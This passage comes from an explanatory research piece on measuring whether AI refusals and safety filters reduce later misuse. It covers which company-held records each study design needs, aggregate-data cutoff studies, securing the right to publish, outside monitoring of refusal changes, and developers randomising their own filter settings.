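The comparison then includes every prompt that the model sometimes refuses, whatever its safety score. Chance alone must determine which of these conversations are refused, so the reruns must use the same model version, account settings and conversation history. The comparison still excludes prompts that the model always refuses, which are likely to include the most blatant ones.

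### Who has the data

Nearly all of these designs need records that only the AI company holds:

| Design | Records it needs | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly different cutoff | Exact scores, refusals and later behaviour for each user | The AI company |
| Users with the same history | The same, with account histories from before the request | The AI company |
| Two groups with different cutoffs | The same, with the cutoff that applied to each account | The AI company |
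| Rules with many inputs | The full decision rule and its inputs | The AI company |
| Randomising in a band | Control over the system and a record of each random draw | The AI company, or a developer who sets their own filter |
| Classifier updates | Old and new classifiers, and prompts from both periods | The AI company |
| Delays | Times of requests, reviews and sanctions | The AI company, or a community's moderators |
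| Chance variation | Repeated prompts and what users did next | The AI company; public chat logs hold a limited version |

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of real Claude use. Anthropic collected the data with its own analysis tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to express interest.

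Aggregate data could be enough for a basic cutoff study. For each narrow range of distance from the cutoff, the company would report the number of first attempts, the number refused and the number of users who later misused the system. A researcher could fit the lines and run a density test from those counts without seeing a conversation or learning the cutoff. But the researcher would have to trust the company's definition of a first attempt and its misuse labels.

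Permission to publish is a separate problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). A company might raise the same concern about its safety scores, and it would also have an interest in withholding a finding that its refusals do not work. Researchers should therefore settle the right to publish before anyone sees the results.

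Outsiders can find out when a model's refusals change, even without the company's help. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that regularly asks several models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. It confirmed that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had announced. It also detected unannounced changes, including a rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text in August 2025. Such monitoring can show when a natural experiment began, but it can't show how refusals affect users' later behaviour, because the researchers send the prompts themselves.

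Developers who build on Google's cloud models are better placed, because they control the filter and can see what their own users do next. A developer could randomise a filter setting for low-risk requests and publish the result without needing access to Google's logs. The findings would apply to that app's users, and the developer would not see what those users did on other services.
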